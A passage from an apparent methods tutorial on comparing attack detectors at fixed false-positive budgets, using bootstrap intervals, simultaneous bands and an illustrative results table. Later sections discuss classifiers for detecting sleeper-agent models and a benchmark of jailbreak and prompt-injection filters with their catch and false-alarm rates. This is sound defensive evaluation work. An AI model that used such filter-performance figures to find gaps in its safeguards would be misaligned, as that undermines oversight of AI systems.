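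Collecting more attacks barely narrows the full interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the controls. With 2,000 attacks, the full interval is still ±13 points, while the narrower interval shrinks to ±3 points and would make B's five-point lead look secure. With thresholds set from 1,000 controls, A would catch more attacks than B for roughly one calibration set in five, no matter how many attacks the evaluator tested.

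### A paired bootstrap and a band for all budgets

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. To compare two detectors at one budget, the evaluator draws calibration controls with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, then does the same for the attacks, keeping both detectors' scores for each item together. The evaluator then resets each detector's threshold on the redrawn controls, calculates both detection rates on the redrawn attacks, and subtracts one from the other. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates. If the items come in groups, such as several versions of one request, the evaluator redraws whole groups.

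Robin and colleagues' software includes a test of this kind, which recalculates the detection rate at the chosen false-positive rate in every redraw. The software uses 2,000 redraws by default, but in their experience it takes 10,000 to estimate the second significant digit fairly well.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, explain why a simple comparison of two proportions is wrong here. They compare programs that rank chemical compounds for drug testing, where the budget is the share of compounds a laboratory can test. Each program's cutoff depends on all of its scores, so the number of active compounds above the cutoff does not follow a binomial distribution. The programs also tend to agree about which compounds look promising, so their errors partly cancel in the difference, and a paired analysis can detect smaller differences.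 If the errors of A and B had a correlation of 0.5, the interval of ±14 points would shrink to about ±10.

*MammoDiff*, a paper on finding abnormalities in mammograms, reports intervals only for the AUROC, because resetting the threshold in every redraw mixes uncertainty about the metric with instability in the threshold. Separating the two is reasonable when describing one frozen detector, but a comparison at a shared budget should include the instability, since neither detector's threshold is known exactly. Reporting both intervals, one with the threshold fixed and one with it reset in every redraw, avoids the ambiguity.

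An interval for each budget is enough if the evaluator chose one budget in advance. Someone who looks along the whole curve for a difference has more chances to find one by luck, and needs a band that is valid at all the budgets at once. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices (2021)* gives a recipe for a single curve, which also works for the difference between two:

1. Calculate the difference and its standard error at each budget on a fine grid.
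2. In each of 1,000 simulated repetitions, find the largest deviation from the original difference anywhere on the grid, measured in standard errors.
3. Take the value that 95% of these largest deviations do not exceed.
4. Use that value in place of the usual 1.96 when drawing the limits at every budget.

*Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines (2018)* uses percentiles instead of standard errors, choosing the narrowest percentile limits that contain at least 95% of the redrawn curves over their whole length.

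Neither the bootstrap nor the band is reliable for a budget whose threshold depends on one control. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, about 63% of bootstrap resamples contain the control with that score and leave the threshold unchanged. In the others the threshold can only move down, although a new set of controls could just as well have pushed it up. Li and Yu treat the extreme tail, such as the top 0.1%, as a separate problem with its own methods, because the usual estimates of the curve's slope become unreliable where observations are sparse.

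### A model results table

The table applies the procedure to detectors A and B, with 1% as the primary budget. It assumes 1,000 calibration controls, 1,000 fresh controls and 500 attacks from one family. The detection rates match the detectors' theoretical curves, and the false-alarm counts are invented to show ordinary chance variation. The intervals beside each detection rate treat the threshold as fixed, while those for the difference between A and B include the error in both thresholds.

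| Budget | False alarms in 1,000 fresh controls (A, B) | TPR of A | TPR of B | A minus B, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1, 1 | 11% (9 to 15) | 22% (18 to 26) | −11, no reliable interval | Too few controls |
| 1% (primary) | 11, 9 | 39% (34 to 43) | 44% (39 to 48) | −5 (−19 to +9) | Cannot tell |
| 5% | 48, 53 | 70% (66 to 74) | 65% (61 to 69) | +5 (−4 to +14) | Cannot tell |
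| 10% | 97, 104 | 83% (80 to 86) | 75% (71 to 79) | +8 (+2 to +15) | A leads |

Under step 3, the evaluator would have dropped the 0.1% row from the comparison, even though it looks like the clearest result for B. B catches twice as many attacks in that row, and the intervals around the two detection rates do not overlap. But each threshold is set by a single calibration score, and each realized rate is based on a single false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.6%. Across 95% of possible calibration sets, a threshold set this way would catch between 1% and 24% of attacks for A and between 6% and 33% for B. The row could still appear in an appendix, with its false-alarm count of one beside it.

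The order of the two detectors reverses at 1% and 5%, as it does in the model that generated the numbers, but this sample is not enough to establish the reversal because both intervals include zero. Only the 10% interval excludes zero and so favours one detector. Correcting for looking at three budgets would widen that interval to run from just above 0 to about 16 points.

### Three conclusions the data can support

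An evaluator can say that one detector leads over a stated range of budgets if the whole band for the difference lies on one side of zero throughout that range. For example, the claim "A leads from 5% to 20%" doesn't extend to a budget of 1%.

The evaluator can say that the order reverses between two budgets if one detector is clearly ahead at the first and the other is clearly ahead at the second. With ten times as many controls and attacks, and the same detection rates, B's lead at 1% would have an interval of 0.5 to 9.5 points, and A's lead at 5% an interval of about 2 to 8 points. The evaluator could then report that the order reverses between 1% and 5%, but not that the crossing is at 2.3%. If the evaluator named these two budgets in advance, the usual 95% intervals are sufficient, because the claim requires both to exclude zero. An evaluator who chose the budgets after looking at the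 curve should use the simultaneous band.

If neither condition holds, the data do not show which detector is better. *TriTower-m6Am*, a paper on predicting chemical modifications of RNA, reports a model that found more true sites than a rival at all six false-positive rates compared, from 30% to 60%. But it led by only one to seven sites out of 320, and the interval for the difference included zero at every rate. This does not show that the two models are equally good, since a small real advantage would produce much the same result.

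The conclusion can also depend on the range. Robin and colleagues compared the clinical scale with a blood marker. At false-positive rates below 10%, the two had almost the same partial AUROC (p = 0.8). Where a test catches at least 90% of the patients who do poorly, the scale was clearly better (p = 0.005). The researchers wanted a test with few false alarms, so they concluded that no difference mattered for their purpose. Someone who picked the range after seeing both p-values could have reported either result.

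### Why several budgets are not several tests

The six small advantages in the RNA comparison all come from the same scores, so they don't count as six separate confirmations. A detector that catches an attack at a 1% budget also catches it at 5%, and an unusual calibration set can shift several thresholds in the same direction. Results at neighbouring budgets therefore tend to be wrong together. Adding budgets to the grid makes the curve easier to read but does not add evidence.

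Blakely deals with this problem when comparing how eleven detectors of industrial tampering rank on a real plant and on a simulator. The comparison uses a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. Tau is computed from every pair of detectors and is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ten of the eleven detectors had usable operating points at strict budgets.

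| Budget | Kendall's tau between plant and simulator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.32 | −0.13 to 0.73 |

Four of the five intervals exclude zero, but counting them as four successful tests would overstate the evidence. Blakely instead ran one joint test, which shuffles the detectors' names, applies the same shuffle at every budget, and recalculates the average tau. The observed average was 0.47, and random shuffles produced an average at least that large about one time in 41 (p ≈ 0.02).

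That result depends on how Blakely combined the data. The test disturbances came in four tiers of severity. With only tier 2, where the disturbances stray well outside normal operation but not far enough to trigger a simple limit alarm, the average tau fell to 0.23 and p rose to about 0.16. Pooling all combinations of disturbance and tier gave a p-value of about 0.15, and leaving out one disturbance at a time gave p-values from 0.03 to 0.09. Blakely therefore claims that the two rankings are positively associated, but not that the association is statistically significant.

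These correlations compare the plant with the simulator at each budget, not one budget with another. Tau could equal 1 at both budgets even if every detector changed rank between 0.1% and 5%, as long as the changes were the same at both sites. The fall from 0.54 to 0.32 is therefore not evidence that loosening the budget reorders the detectors. The intervals also overlap heavily, so the fall is weak evidence that the two sites agree less at 5%, and Blakely draws no conclusion from it.

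Blakely's data support reporting each kind of attack separately, because changing the disturbance altered the detectors' order more than changing the site did. At the 0.1% budget, the median tau between two different disturbances at the same site was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 for the same disturbance at the two sites.

### What researchers report now

Carlini and colleagues' advice on reporting has reached AI alignment research. Anthropic published classifiers that detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The classifiers' AUROCs were between 97% and 99%, too close together to be of much use for comparison. Anthropic also enlarged the part of the plots with false-positive rates up to 5%, where readers could estimate detection at a false-positive rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Following Carlini and colleagues' advice,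 a privacy researcher asked for detection rates at fixed low false-positive rates and for plots with logarithmic axes. A reply supplied both for the main result without a new experiment.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) benchmarked 33 systems that screen prompts or replies for language models, including both specialized safety filters and general language models asked to act as filters. They report each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost separately, arguing that a combined score would hide which system to choose for a given limit on delay. Every rate on their leaderboard has a 95% interval, and they compare the top systems using paired tests corrected for the number of comparisons.

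Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, had the highest detection rate for jailbreaks, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.2, a general model, detected 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of those harmless requests. Adding random flags to GPT-5.2's verdicts until it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests would raise its detection rate to about 98%. On these figures, Lakera Guard is worse than GPT-5.2 with random flags.

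On prompt injection, the choice of filter depends on how many false positives an operator can tolerate. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 14.4%, and PIGuard caught 92.1% with a rate of 0.3%. By the same calculation, adding random flags to PIGuard until it matched Lakera Guard's false-positive rate would raise its catch rate to about 93%, still below Lakera Guard's. Few operators could tolerate flagging one harmless prompt in seven, but those who could might prefer Lakera Guard.

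Waibl and colleagues report each system at its existing operating point rather than across a range of false-positive budgets. Some of their control sets are also small or narrow. The filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 unambiguously harmless ones, but by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate on such requests could still be as high as 1%. The researchers repeated the test five times, which measures how much the system's answers vary but adds no new controls. All the harmless prompts in one of their jailbreak collections are disguised versions of a single request.

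Outsiders cannot sweep every safeguard. BELLS-O leaves out Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for its own models, because companies usually run such filters around their own systems and do not offer them separately. Only the developer can score a large set of harmless traffic through these filters at several thresholds, so readers depend on the developer to publish the realized false-positive rate and describe the controls behind it.

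### Selective quotation and too many numbers

A company that publishes a sweep has more results to quote selectively. The maker of detector A could advertise its lead at a 10% budget and leave out the result at 1%. The main protection against this is to declare the primary budget in advance, because the headline figure must then come from that budget, whichever detector it favours. If the detectors rank in the opposite order at another budget, the company should report that in the same sentence as the headline figure.

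Publishing only one budget does not prevent selective reporting, because the author may have tried several. If the full sweep is published, anyone can compare the advertised figure with the rest of the table. People who see only the advertised figure are less protected, so the author needs to declare a headline budget even when the full results are public.

A sweep may also produce too many numbers to read. Tehabsim and colleagues' comparison has five detectors, four models and twelve attack families, which makes 240 detection rates at each budget and 960 across four budgets. The main text can give the results by family at the primary budget, the averages and realized false-positive rates at the other budgets, and one plot of the curves. It can also include a short list of families whose detection rates change sharply between budgets, such as SAA when MTK runs on Mistral. The remaining rates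 can go in the file of scores, where a reader with a different budget can look them up.
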